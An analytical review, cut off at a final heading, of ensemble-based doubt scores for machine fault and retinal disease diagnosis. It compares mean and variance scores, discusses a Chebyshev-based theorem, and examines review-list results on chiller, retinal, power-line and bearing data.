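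*Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, December 2024) compared ensembles with single-network methods on vibration data from motor bearings. The data covered one healthy condition and five faults. The team left out one condition at a time, trained on the other five, and counted how often each method flagged the missing one as unfamiliar.

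With a cut-off based only on familiar conditions, an ensemble of four networks in two designs flagged 97.5% of the unfamiliar readings, while four networks of the same design flagged 93.9%. Ten runs of a dropout network flagged 71.4%, and ten runs of a Bayesian network, which draws new weights from learned ranges on each run, flagged 70.4%. The methods flagged between 9% and 15% of familiar readings, so the mixed ensemble's advantage did not come from flagging more readings of both kinds.

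These figures are probably optimistic. The team cut each recording into windows of 512 measurements, starting a new window every 200, so neighbouring windows shared 312. It then split the windows randomly between training and testing. Many of the familiar test windows therefore overlapped with training windows, which would make the models' predictions on them unusually certain and make the unfamiliar windows stand out more.

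Small changes were again harder to detect than large ones. When the team added strong noise to familiar conditions, the mixed ensemble flagged 87% to 100% of the affected readings, depending on the type of noise. With slight noise, it flagged 48% to 59%. The ensembles took more than twice as long to train as the single networks. They took less than half as long to run because they needed four predictions per reading instead of ten.

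A group at Linköping University used ensembles differently in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*, training each network only on data from healthy operation. Each network predicts what a sensor should read and how much that reading normally varies. A large gap between the prediction and the measurement suggests a fault.

The design separates two kinds of uncertainty. The average of the members' predicted variances estimates ordinary noise, such as sensor error. The variance of their predicted means measures their disagreement, which should rise when the machine enters conditions absent from the training data. In a demonstration, ten networks learned a simple curve from inputs between −2 and 2, and their predictions spread apart outside that range.

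If the members disagree too much, the system treats the reading as out of range and draws no conclusion about a fault. Otherwise, it raises an alarm if the gap exceeds 2.576 times the predicted standard deviation, a limit meant to give 1% false alarms. The limit therefore widens when the reading is naturally noisy.

The group tested this on a simulated pair of water tanks, the system that injects urea into a truck's exhaust to reduce pollution, and the air intake of a petrol engine. The table shows the effect of the disagreement rule alone, with the adjustable alarm limit in use throughout. "Diagnosis error" is a combined measure of how much the diagnostic system's list of possible faults differs from the correct list.

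| System | Disagreement rule | False alarms | Missed faults | Diagnosis error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tanks | Off | 1.2% | 15.1% | 3.5% |
| Water tanks | On | 1.2% | 16.8% | 1.1% |
| Truck exhaust | Off | 3.8% | 47.9% | 3.3% |
| Truck exhaust | On | 3.7% | 50.9% | 2.9% |
| Engine air intake | Off | 0.5% | 35.9% | 0.8% |
| Engine air intake | On | 0.5% | 38.4% | 0.7% |

The disagreement rule made the diagnoses more accurate and hardly changed the rate of false alarms, but it raised the share of missed faults by two to three percentage points. It missed more faults because a fault can push a machine into unfamiliar conditions, and the rule then discards the evidence. The Berkeley method instead sends the reading to a technician when the models disagree. The Linköping group did not test that approach, but the readings its rule discarded would be natural candidates for review.

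The paper also describes a blind spot that adding more networks would not remove. All the networks learned from the same data and differed mainly in their starting weights, so they were not truly independent. If none of them learned to rely on a particular sensor, a strange value from that sensor may not change their predictions, so they will still agree.

A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, does not depend on what the networks learned to use. When the group replaced the disagreement rule with one, the diagnosis error fell from 1.1% to 0.9% on the tanks and from 2.9% to 2.5% on the truck. On the engine, which has more inputs, the error rose from 0.7% to about 1%. Such boundaries become less reliable as the number of inputs grows, because the training data is spread more thinly.

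## Ensemble average or ensemble variance as the measure of doubt

Engineers usually measure an ensemble's uncertainty about a reading with either a mean score or a variance score. The mean score depends on how close the members' average output is to the detection threshold, and the variance score depends on how widely their outputs spread around that average. In several comparisons by the Berkeley team in 2020, the mean score was better at finding incipient faults and the variance score at finding unseen fault types.

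### Formulas for the doubt scores

Write ȳ for the average of the K outputs ŷ⁽¹⁾, …, ŷ⁽ᴷ⁾, and τ for the detection threshold, as before. Jin and colleagues list four scores, each meant to rise with doubt:

mean score = 1 − |ȳ − τ|

entropy score = −[ȳ log ȳ + (1 − ȳ) log(1 − ȳ)]

variance score = Σ (ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − ȳ)² / (K − 1)

KL score = (1/K) Σ [ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ log(ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ / ȳ) + (1 − ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾) log((1 − ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾) / (1 − ȳ))]

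The sums run over the K members. Entropy measures unpredictability. It is zero when ȳ is 0 or 1 and highest when ȳ is 0.5. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The KL score is the average divergence of the members' answers from the ensemble's.

Three of the Berkeley papers print the variance score without the square. This must be a misprint, because deviations from an average add up to zero, so every reading would have a doubt score of zero. Their KL formula also lacks the second term, for the "normal" class, and the division by K.

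The mean and entropy scores use only the average, which can hide disagreement between members. The variance and KL scores measure that disagreement but don't account for how close the average is to the threshold. Tan and colleagues give the example of an ensemble whose members all output 0.5. The variance and KL scores are then both zero, even though the reading is highly uncertain.

### The mean score as a second threshold

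The method ranks only "normal" verdicts, and for these ȳ is never above τ. The distance |ȳ − τ| is therefore τ − ȳ, which gives

mean score = 1 − τ + ȳ

So the mean score rises in step with the average, and a reading exceeds the doubt cut-off ũ exactly when

ȳ > τ − (1 − ũ)

With τ = 0.5 and ũ = 0.8, an average above 0.5 raises an alarm, and a reading with an average between 0.3 and 0.5 is sent for review. A larger review budget θ would lower the 0.3 threshold.

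This version does not measure disagreement directly, and an engineer could apply it to a single classifier. The ensemble still helps, because its average is usually a better guide than one classifier's output, and because an average in the middle often means the members disagree.

Jin and colleagues note that the entropy score gives the same ranking as the mean score when τ = 0.5. For "normal" verdicts, the rankings also match at any lower threshold, since entropy rises steadily as ȳ goes from 0 to 0.5. They differ only when τ is above 0.5. With τ = 0.7, for example, an average of 0.6 is closer to an alarm than an average of 0.5 but has lower entropy.

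The variance score gives the same ranking too if the members cast only yes-or-no votes. Suppose a share p of the members vote "faulty" (an output of 1) and the rest vote "normal" (an output of 0). Then ȳ = p. The squared deviation is (1 − p)² for each of the pK members who vote "faulty" and p² for each of the other (1 − p)K, and these add up to Kp(1 − p). So

variance score = K / (K − 1) × p(1 − p)

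The variance score rises with p until p reaches one half. With ten members, one "faulty" vote gives a score of 0.10, three give 0.23 and five give 0.28. If τ is one half, no "normal" verdict has a p above one half, so both scores rank the "normal" verdicts with the most "faulty" votes first. Fully grown decision trees come close to this case, because they normally output exactly 0 or 1.

### Where the rankings differ

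The two scores can disagree when the outputs take values between 0 and 1. Suppose an ensemble of ten members with a threshold of 0.5 evaluates two readings. On reading A, nine members output 0.02 and one outputs 0.95. On reading B, all ten output 0.30. Both readings count as normal.

| | Reading A: nine at 0.02, one at 0.95 | Reading B: ten at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.113 | 0.300 |
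| Mean score | 0.613 | 0.800 |
| Entropy score | 0.353 | 0.611 |
| Variance score | 0.086 | 0 |
| KL score | 0.245 | 0 |

B ranks first on the mean and entropy scores, and A ranks first on the variance and KL scores. No "normal" verdict could rank below B on variance.

The better choice depends on why the members gave these outputs. Reading B may come from a region where healthy readings and mild faults overlap, so that about three in ten readings there are faulty. A list of such readings would have a false-negative precision of 30%, which would be very good. For reading A, the tenth member may be a poor classifier, so its output may mean little. But if it is the only member trained with a particular sensor, its output may be the only evidence of a fault.

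### The theorem in favour of the mean score

Tan and colleagues proved a theorem in July 2020 that favours the mean score, and Jin and colleagues used it again in August. It assumes that the members' outputs for a reading are independent draws from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve. A larger α means higher outputs, which the theorem equates with a more severe case. It also assumes that α + β has the same value, c, for every reading. The outputs then have

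average μ = α / c

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (1 + c)

Now take two readings, i and j, where i is the milder case and j the more ambiguous one (αᵢ < αⱼ ≤ βⱼ). A good doubt score should put j first. The expected differences between their scores are

gap in mean score = μⱼ − μᵢ

gap in variance score = (μⱼ − μᵢ)(1 − μᵢ − μⱼ) / (1 + c)

Both gaps are positive, and the gap in variance score is always the smaller. With only K members, however, the actual scores vary around their expected values, and i may come out ahead by chance. The proof limits the probability of this with Chebyshev's inequality, a general rule that a random quantity seldom lands many standard deviations from its average:

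P(misranking) ≤ [variance of i's score + variance of j's score] / gap²

The variances on the right shrink roughly in proportion to 1/K. The theorem leaves out their other factors and gives the limit for both scores as "of order" 1 / (K × gap²). The mean score has the larger gap and therefore the lower limit, so the team concludes that it is probably the more robust choice.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the limits alone, because a smaller upper limit on an error rate doesn't guarantee a smaller error rate. The theorem also leaves out factors that differ between the two scores because they depend on each score's units. Multiplying every variance score by 100 would not change the ranking, but it could make the gap in variance score larger than the gap in mean score.

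We can compare the error rates more directly by assuming an ensemble of ten members whose outputs follow Beta(2, 8) for the milder reading and Beta(4, 6) for the more ambiguous one. The averages are 0.2 and 0.4, and c is 10 for both. The last row of the table assumes that the difference between the two readings' scores is normally distributed. This approximation is rough for the variance score, because variances estimated from ten outputs are skewed.

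| | Mean score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.200 | 0.0073 |
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.060 | 0.0120 |
| Gap in standard deviations | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| Chebyshev limit on misranking | 9% | 273% |
| Estimated chance of misranking | 0.05% | 27% |

The mean score is far better here, as the team concluded, but Chebyshev's inequality could not have shown this because its limits are too loose. The limit for the variance is 273%, which rules nothing out because a rate cannot exceed 100%, and the limit of 9% for the mean score is about 200 times the estimated rate.

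Most of the average's advantage comes from the assumption that α + β is constant. If it is, the average determines the variance, so the spread of the outputs adds nothing to a precisely known average. A variance is also harder to estimate from ten outputs than an average. With infinitely many members, the advantage would disappear, because both scores would rank the readings identically by the theorem's corollary.

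If the sum of the two Beta parameters is not constant, variance can rank readings better than the mean. Suppose a healthy reading follows Beta(2, 8) and a missed fault follows Beta(0.5, 2), for which most members output values near zero and a few output much higher ones. Both distributions have an average of 0.2, so the mean score would misrank the two readings about half the time. By the same bell-curve approximation, the variance score would misrank them only about 12% of the time.

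The team checked its assumption by fitting beta curves to the members' outputs for a sample of readings and photographs, nine at each severity level for each type of model. The fits test whether the outputs roughly follow a beta distribution, but not whether α + β is constant, because each fit has its own α and β.

The theorem's other assumption, that the members are independent, also favours the mean score. In practice the members share some errors, and an error that shifts every output by the same amount changes the mean but not the variance.

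### Results on early faults and early disease

The experiments on incipient faults agree with the theorem. Jin and colleagues tested both scores on the chiller and the retinal photographs. The mean score generally resulted in fewer missed cases than the variance score. It also had higher false-negative precision, so the reduction did not come just from sending more cases for review.

The table shows the share of healthy eyes among the photographs to which the healthcare paper's stacking ensembles gave the highest doubt scores. In the whole collection, the share was 73.6%.

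| Most doubtful photographs | Mean score | Variance score | KL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 8.2% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Top 5% | 5.1% | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| Top 2% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Top 1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

At the very top of the list, all three scores avoided healthy eyes about equally well. But the table's rankings include every photograph, even those the ensemble called diseased. The method ranks only the "healthy" verdicts for review, and among these the mean score was better even with a small budget. With a nominal budget of 1%, 49% of the verdicts it selected were missed cases, compared with 37% for the variance score. At 2%, the figures were 42% and 35%.

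The two scores' lists still overlapped heavily. With a nominal review budget of 5%, the mean score selected 2,285 "healthy" verdicts on average and the variance score 2,162, with about 1,880 in common. Adding the 284 photographs that only the variance score selected to the mean score's list would have found about 57 more missed cases. That is one in five of the added photographs, a lower share than on the mean score's list.

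Combining the two measures did not help detection much either. The score from the July paper by Jin and colleagues, which subtracts the spread from the average probability of "normal", detected about as many mild chiller faults as the average alone. They suggest that the average already reflects most of the disagreement, as it would if the members nearly always output 0 or 1. The combined score did make the ensembles, especially the random forests, better at identifying which fault was present.

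### The reversal on unseen fault types

In their other August paper, Tan and colleagues compared the two scores on unseen fault types, using the fault groups left out during cross-validation. They counted the missed faults that would remain if experts corrected every missed fault sent to them. Both scores reduced this number compared with no review, and this time the variance score left fewer missed faults than the mean score.

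The paper acknowledges that this appears to contradict the team's earlier results. It notes that the earlier work concerned mild forms of known faults, but leaves the reason for the difference to future research.

The size of the reversal is somewhat uncertain. Tan and colleagues show it only in charts, for the eight groups of faults that were hard to detect. They also compare the two scores by the number of missed faults that remain, without reporting false-negative precision. Engineers set the cut-off ũ on development data, which contains no unseen faults, so the two scores may have flagged different numbers of readings for experts in the test. If the variance score flagged more, that could explain part of its advantage.

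If the reversal is real, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for unseen fault types. If the members were independent and α + β were constant, the variance score could at best match the mean score in a very large ensemble. In ensembles of five or ten, like those in this test, it should usually do worse.

### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A possible explanation is the distinction between two sources of doubt that the Linköping group built into its diagnostic system. Some readings are ambiguous because healthy and faulty machines both produce them. This doubt comes from noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and more training data of the same kind would not resolve it. Other readings are doubtful because the training data contained nothing like them. More data could reduce this doubt, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty).

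An ensemble gives a way to estimate the two separately. If every member outputs 0.30, they agree that the reading is ambiguous, which suggests noise. If some output 0.02 and others 0.95, the training data did not determine the answer, which suggests ignorance. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, give formulas that split total doubt into these two parts. For a detector with two classes, two of them can be written as

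entropy of ȳ = average entropy of the members' outputs + KL score

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = average of ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾(1 − ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾) + average of (ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − ȳ)²

In both formulas, the left side is total doubt, the first term on the right is noise and the second is ignorance. The ignorance term in the second formula is the variance score up to a constant factor. So if τ is at most 0.5, the mean and entropy scores rank "normal" verdicts by total doubt, while the variance and KL scores rank them by ignorance alone. For reading A in the earlier example, the entropy of 0.353 splits into 0.108 of noise and 0.245 of ignorance. For reading B, the entropy of 0.611 is all noise.

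There is a good argument for ranking cases by total doubt when the ensemble's outputs are reliable. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, studied models that may decline to answer their most doubtful cases. They proved that declining cases in order of expected error, highest first, gives the lowest error on the remaining cases, averaged over all possible numbers of refusals. The expected error of a "normal" verdict is the probability that the machine is faulty. The ensemble estimates this probability by its mean score, ȳ, so the best ranking is by ȳ.

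The proof requires the estimates to rank the cases correctly by risk. That is plausible for an incipient fault, because the ensemble average should rise as the readings approach those of a severe fault in the training data. For an unseen fault type, nothing in training would make the average higher than it is for an ambiguous healthy reading. The members' outputs may still vary more for the unseen fault, because the training data did not constrain them for such readings.

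Ambiguous healthy readings could then push unseen faults off the list ranked by mean score. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the entropy of the average is a reliable sign of unfamiliar input only when there are no ambiguous familiar inputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that this entropy can mislead when used to find unfamiliar data. The variance score is low for readings that all the members rate as equally ambiguous, which leaves more of the expert reviews for readings on which the members differ.

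Experiments with photographs give this explanation some support. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) took ensembles trained on one collection of everyday pictures and tested them on pictures from another. The KL score, which the paper calls mutual information, separated the two collections better than entropy did. For an ordinary deep ensemble, the average KL score was 3.2 times as high on the unfamiliar pictures as on the familiar ones.

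Hofman and colleagues compared measures of ignorance in a similar test, using three unfamiliar collections. They rated each measure on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With deep ensembles, the KL score reached 0.86 to 0.87 and a measure equivalent to the variance score reached 0.85 to 0.87. A third measure, which registers disagreement only when members favour different classes, reached 0.76 to 0.78. An engineer who replaced the members' outputs with votes might therefore lose much of the information that helps identify unfamiliar readings.

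### How much of the reversal this explains

The explanation fits the results on unseen fault types better than those on incipient faults. In some of the chiller tests, the training data contained no mild faults, so uncertainty about them should also have come from a lack of data. The mean score still generally did better, probably because the readings of a worsening fault cross one member's boundary after another, which raises both the mean and the disagreement. The mean's usefulness may depend on whether it rises with the risk of a fault, which it can do even without similar training data.

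Disagreement is also an imperfect sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. One trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the picture has the features that distinguish cats from dogs. The Linköping group described a similar blind spot, in which a new fault's variance score will be close to zero if no member relies on the sensor that the fault affects.

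Li and colleagues add that ignorance in this sense shrinks as the training data grows, even if the new data contains nothing unfamiliar. They showed this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a range of possible weights to represent ignorance. With more training pictures the range narrowed, and the classifier became worse at detecting pictures of anything else. If a plant collected years of readings on the same five faults, its ensemble members could likewise agree more closely about a sixth, even though the readings contained no examples of it. The variance score's advantage on unseen types might therefore be smaller there than in the Berkeley tests.

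Tan and colleagues did not measure noise and ignorance separately on their fault data, so the explanation remains untested on the data most relevant here. A direct test would compare the missed readings of each left-out fault type with healthy readings that have the same average output. If the missed faults had clearly higher ensemble variance, disagreement would add information that the average lacks.

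Engineers could run the same comparison on their own records before choosing a score. They could leave one fault type at a time out of the training data to see which score finds more unseen faults at an equal number of reviews, then leave out the mild readings of known faults to see which finds more incipient ones. If one score did better on unseen faults and the other on incipient faults, the plant could divide its reviews between two lists, though each list would be shorter.

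## How many missed faults the method recovers in tests

In the most detailed test of the method, which used photographs of eyes rather than machine readings, reviewing a nominal 5% of "healthy" verdicts cut the number of missed cases by 29%. Tests on the chiller data also favour the method, but the papers show those results only in charts. Two studies from 2026 tested related ways of deferring doubtful cases, one on simulated power lines and the other on bearings. All these tests used stored or simulated data with known answers, so they show which cases a model would select but not what a technician would find in them.

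### Missed cases in the retinal study

The retinal test used stacking ensembles of ten networks, trained with only a fifth of the available early-stage (mild and moderate) images. Tan and colleagues report that a 5% review budget reduced missed cases by 29.08% with the mean score and by 26.14% with the variance score. After each percentage they give a number of people in brackets, 1,918 and 1,997, which looks like the number of cases recovered. Their supplementary table shows that these are the cases still missed after review. Dividing each by the share that remained gives the number missed without review:

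1,918.15 / (1 − 0.2908) ≈ 2,705

1,997.65 / (1 − 0.2614) ≈ 2,705

Averaged over several ensembles, review recovered about 787 cases with the mean score and 707 with the variance score. A second table in the same paper gives 820 and 670. The overall reduction is similar in both tables, but the gap between the two scores is 80 cases in the first and 150 in the second.

The mean score found about three times as many missed cases as chance would. According to the counts in Jin's dissertation, 7,701 of about 30,400 test images showed disease that needed referral. The ensemble detected roughly 5,000 of these, so it classified at most about 25,400 images as healthy. The review list held 2,285 images, or at least 9% of the "healthy" verdicts. A random selection of that size would contain at least 243 missed cases on average. A random check of only 5% would find about 135, which would make the mean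 score nearly six times as good as chance, but that comparison uses a shorter list than the one reviewed.

The list probably grew because the team set the cut-off on development data that contained few ambiguous images. After the team removed four-fifths of the early-stage images, the rest made up about 4% of the development set, compared with 32% of the test set. When the team kept all the early-stage images, these made up 17% of the development set, and the list shrank to 1,572 images, about 6% of "healthy" verdicts.

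The next table shows results for the mean score at each nominal budget. The second and fourth columns come from the paper's list of selected images, and the last from its count of remaining misses. The other two are calculated from the dissertation's counts and are minimum values, because every false alarm shrinks the pool of "healthy" verdicts.

| Nominal budget | Images reviewed | Share of "healthy" verdicts | Missed cases on the list | Missed cases in a random list | Reduction in missed cases |
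|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 581 | 2.3% | 286 | 62 | 9.4% |
| 2% | 1,088 | 4.3% | 459 | 116 | 16.3% |
| 5% | 2,285 | 9.0% | 820 | 243 | 29.1% |
| 10% | 3,843 | 15.1% | 1,164 | 409 | 41.3% |
| 15% | 5,169 | 20.3% | 1,402 | 550 | 49.7% |

Larger budgets recovered more missed cases, but a smaller share of the extra reviews found one. About half of the first 581 images were missed cases, compared with 18% of the 1,326 images added between the 10% and 15% budgets. That 18% was still higher than the roughly 11% that random checks would find. At the largest budget, doctors would re-examine a fifth of all "healthy" verdicts, and half of the missed cases would still get no review.

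The result also held on Messidor-2, the separate collection of retinal photographs. With the same training data and a nominal 5% budget, the mean score reduced missed cases by 27%, from about 219 to 161, and the variance score reduced them by 21%. The mean score's list averaged 104 images, two-thirds of which were missed cases.

The paper gives no reliable figure for ensembles made from a single network because two of its tables disagree. For Monte Carlo dropout, one table lists 469 missed cases among the images selected with a 5% budget, but the other shows the total number of missed cases falling by only 59. For test-time augmentation, the two figures are 628 and 74. Some of the Messidor-2 results for ensembles trained on more early-stage images are also inconsistent.

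### Missed readings on the chiller

Jin and colleagues tested ensembles of decision trees and of neural networks on the chiller data, with review budgets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The test set had about 11,600 normal readings, 20,300 from mild faults (levels 1 and 2) and 20,400 from severe faults (levels 3 and 4). The ensembles detected nearly all the severe faults, so almost all the faults they missed were mild.

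Even an ensemble of five detectors left far fewer missed readings than a single detector. Reviewing the lists from the mean and variance scores together recovered hardly any more than reviewing the mean score's list alone. The team shows these results in box plots without giving counts, so there is no figure for chillers equivalent to the 29%.

The false-negative precision in these tests would not apply to a working chiller. Faulty readings outnumbered normal ones by about 3.5 to 1, whereas a real chiller should run normally most of the time. If an ensemble missed 5,000 of the mild-fault readings and raised few false alarms, even a review list chosen at random would have a precision of about 30% in this test.

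The tests also count readings, not faults, and the method could recover many readings of one fault and none of another. The published counts therefore do not show how many separate faults produced at least one reading on the list, or how soon each did, both of which a plant manager would want to know.

A plant with no fault records would have to train its detectors on normal readings alone. The team tried this with one-class support vector machines. These missed more faults, both mild and severe, than the trees and networks did, and combining them into ensembles helped little.

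### Lowering the threshold instead

An engineer can also catch more faults without a second list by lowering the detection threshold τ. Jin and colleagues set τ to allow false-alarm rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10% on the development data. As the allowed rate rose, the detectors missed fewer incipient faults and still caught nearly all the severe ones. On a test set with 11,600 normal readings, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% means about 460 more false alarms.

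The mean score works as a second, lower threshold, so both remedies can give reviewers the same cases. In the retinal test with a nominal 5% budget, the list held 820 missed cases and 1,465 images that needed no referral. Turning all of these into alarms would also have reduced missed cases by 29% for the same extra work, and would have raised the false-positive rate by about six percentage points.

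The tests on early faults and early disease therefore do not show that a review list recovers more missed cases than a lower threshold. Only a score that ranks cases differently from the ensemble average could recover more, but the variance score recovered fewer. Unseen fault types may be an exception, if the variance score's advantage there is real.

A separate list does let technicians treat alarms as urgent and leave doubtful "normal" verdicts until the next routine visit.

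### Adding early faults to the training data

Training on examples of early faults reduces misses before anyone reviews a case. The retinal study measured this by varying the share of early-stage images kept for training. The table shows the results for ensembles of ten networks with the mean score and a nominal 5% budget.

| Early-stage images kept | Missed without review | Images reviewed | Missed after review | Reduction from review |
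|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,705 | 2,285 | 1,918 | 29% |
| 40% | 2,368 | 2,341 | 1,587 | 33% |
| 60% | 2,392 | 2,101 | 1,664 | 30% |
| 80% | 2,251 | 1,838 | 1,674 | 26% |
| 100% | 2,200 | 1,572 | 1,630 | 26% |

Training on all the early-stage images instead of a fifth of them reduced missed cases by 19% without review. Review alone reduced them by 29%, and the two together by 40%, so review was still useful with the full training data. With the full data, the review list was also shorter, and the share of missed cases in it was slightly higher (38% instead of 36%). The table does not include false alarms, so the ensembles trained on all the images might have missed fewer cases partly because they raised more false alarms.

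Two-thirds of the gain from training came from the first step, from 20% to 40%, which added about 1,900 early-stage images and prevented 337 misses in the test set. Reviewing 2,285 test images recovered more than twice as many misses, but the hospital would have to repeat that work for every new batch of patients, whereas a better-trained ensemble keeps its advantage as long as new patients resemble the old ones. But early-stage images made up only about 22% of the collection, so doctors would have to grade nearly 9,000 photographs to find 1,900. Review could supply some of them, because each missed case that a doctor recognises becomes a new labelled example.

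On the chiller, Jin and colleagues found that even a small amount of incipient-fault data in training greatly improved detection of incipient faults. Their smallest amount was a fifth of the mild-fault readings in the development set, or roughly 8,000, which may be more mild-fault data than most plants have. If the team drew that fifth at random from readings taken every ten seconds, it would still cover about three-quarters of the minutes the chiller ran with a mild fault. It would include all six faults at both mild levels, in nearly every operating state. A plant that had recorded one slight leak for one afternoon would have far less varied training data.

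Jin and colleagues recommend combining a lower threshold, some incipient training data and the mean score. If a plant already has examples of mild faults, adding them to the training data is a sensible first step because it takes little extra work. A review list is easiest to justify when a plant lacks such examples, but the cut-off is then also most likely to let through more cases than planned.

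### Deferring doubtful faults on power lines

In *Understanding the Limits of Snapshot-Based Fault Diagnosis in Distribution Networks*, Phung, Le and Nguyen (2026) tested deferral on three simulated power networks with 13, 34 and 123 nodes. They generated about 9,000 faults on each. A program had to identify the type of fault (one line to ground, line to line or all three phases) from the voltages that three sensors measured just before and during the fault. The sensors' simulated error stayed within 1% in 99 out of 100 measurements.

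Every case in this test was a fault, so the errors are wrong fault types, not missed faults. The doubt score was also simpler than the Berkeley one. The researchers used the probability that the classifier, LightGBM, gave to its chosen fault type, and deferred the cases with the lowest probability. They did not measure disagreement among LightGBM's decision trees, which are built in series, each correcting the errors of those before it.

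| | 13 nodes | 34 nodes | 123 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without deferral | 91.9% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| Cases deferred to reach 99% accuracy on the rest | 12.9% | 4.0% | 15.9% |
| Share of all errors in the least certain 10% | 73.8% | 100% | 61.2% |
| Share of the least certain 10% that were errors | 60% | 35% | 62% |
| High-resistance faults in the least certain 10% | 54% | 43% | 45% |

(The fourth row is calculated from the others.) A random 10% of cases would contain 10% of the errors, so this ranking did six to ten times as well as chance, compared with about three times for a list of similar size in the retinal test. One likely reason is that the classifier was trained on the same mixture of easy and difficult faults that it was tested on. The hardest faults had a high electrical resistance, which makes the voltage change so small that sensor error can hide it. Faults of more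 than 10 ohms made up a fifth of the data. The retinal ensembles were trained on few early-stage images but tested on many.

A second doubt score did almost as well without using the classifier. It measured how much closer each new case was to the nearest training example of one fault type than to the nearest example of any other. Deferring 10% of cases by this score caught 69% of the errors on the 13-node network and 56% on the 123-node network. A plant may not need an ensemble to find doubtful cases when most doubt comes from noisy measurements and the training data covers the plant's operating conditions.

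Better sensors reduced the errors directly. With the much smaller error measured on specialised grid sensors (micro-phasor measurement units), accuracy on all cases rose from 91.0% to 97.6% on the 13-node network, from 96.3% to 99.3% on the 34-node network and from 85.9% to 95.3% on the 123-node network. The starting figures do not match the table exactly because these tests placed the three sensors differently. On the largest network, accuracy on all cases stayed below 99% at every sensor accuracy tested, so some deferral could be useful there even with the best equipment.

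### Bearings at an unfamiliar speed

Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, examined how changing operating conditions affects doubt scores. They used vibration recordings from normal bearings and bearings with three kinds of damage. They trained a random forest, a boosted set of trees (XGBoost) and logistic regression, a simple model that takes a weighted sum of its inputs, on recordings made at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute. They then tested the models on recordings made at 1,000 revolutions per minute.

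The ensemble classified 40.6% of the test recordings correctly, less than the 50.0% it would have scored by always answering "normal". When the team held out 800 or 600 revolutions per minute instead, its accuracy was 27.1% and 24.7%. Logistic regression alone reached 57.9% at the highest speed, well ahead of both tree-based models.

Disagreement gave some warning of errors. Among cases where the ensemble's average output looked fairly certain, the verdict was wrong 64% of the time if the three models voted for different classes and 28% of the time if they agreed. But disagreement added little information beyond the average output, and the gain was not statistically significant. An error rate of 28% is also high for cases that seemed certain by both measures, and these errors would rank near the bottom of a review list based on either one.

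The team then compared the doubt scores by how far the error rate fell as more uncertain cases went to experts. Logistic regression's confidence did better than every score based on the three-model ensemble. Part of its lead may come from logistic regression making fewer errors to begin with, if the test judged each score on its own model's diagnoses. Either way, averaging logistic regression with two models that failed at the new speed made the result worse. The standard advice is to remove weak models from an ensemble, but an engineer who tested these three only at familiar speeds might have removed the wrong one.

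A different pair of models gave a more encouraging result. One used features of the vibration over time, the other used its frequencies, and the doubt score measured how far apart their answers were. The error rate among the cases kept, averaged over all possible amounts of deferral, was 0.29 with this score and 0.36 with the entropy of the combined model's output. In a harder version of the test, the figures were 0.54 and 0.73. Disagreement may therefore be more useful between models that use different information about the same machine than between models that use the same features.

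The main ensemble got 59% of its verdicts wrong, too many for any doubt score to fix by sending a small share of cases to experts. Even if a perfect ranking deferred 10% of cases, about 55% of the remaining verdicts would be wrong. At a new speed, it would be safer to stop relying on the detector until engineers have retrained it, and a speed sensor could trigger that without a doubt score.

The results come from only four recordings at the held-out speed. The team cut these into 5,859 overlapping windows, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of windows. For that reason, the team presents its findings as descriptions of this dataset. It also corrected two problems in its earlier work. A random split had put overlapping windows in both the training and test sets, which made accuracy look too high. In a second bearing dataset, two recordings treated as different faults were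 of the same fault at different sampling rates. After that correction, the ensemble made no errors at three of the dataset's four motor loads, so there were no mistakes at those loads to flag with a doubt score.

### What happens to deferred cases in the results

No person or second diagnostic system examined the deferred cases in any of the four studies. The researchers either assumed that every missed fault among these cases would be corrected, or left them out of the results.

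| Study | Data | Errors counted | Deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Laboratory chiller readings | Missed faults | Assumed corrected |
| Tan and colleagues | Archived retinal photographs | Missed disease | Assumed corrected |
| Phung and colleagues | Simulated power-line faults | Wrong fault types | Left out |
| Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues | Laboratory bearing recordings | Wrong verdicts of any kind | Left out |

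The Berkeley figures are therefore a best case. If doctors recognised only 70% of the missed disease on the list, the 29% reduction in the retinal study would fall to about 20%.

Leaving the deferred cases out has a different effect, because the reported accuracy then covers only the easier cases. On the 13-node power network, the classifier was 99% accurate on the 87.1% of cases it kept. Phung and colleagues suggest passing the rest to a slower diagnostic method. If that method identified half of the deferred faults correctly, accuracy over all cases would be

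0.871 × 0.99 + 0.129 × 0.5 ≈ 92.7%

The classifier reached 91.9% accuracy without deferring any cases. For the whole system to be 99% accurate, the slower method would have to be right 99% of the time on the cases hardest for the classifier.

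## Deciding which cases are worth a technician's time

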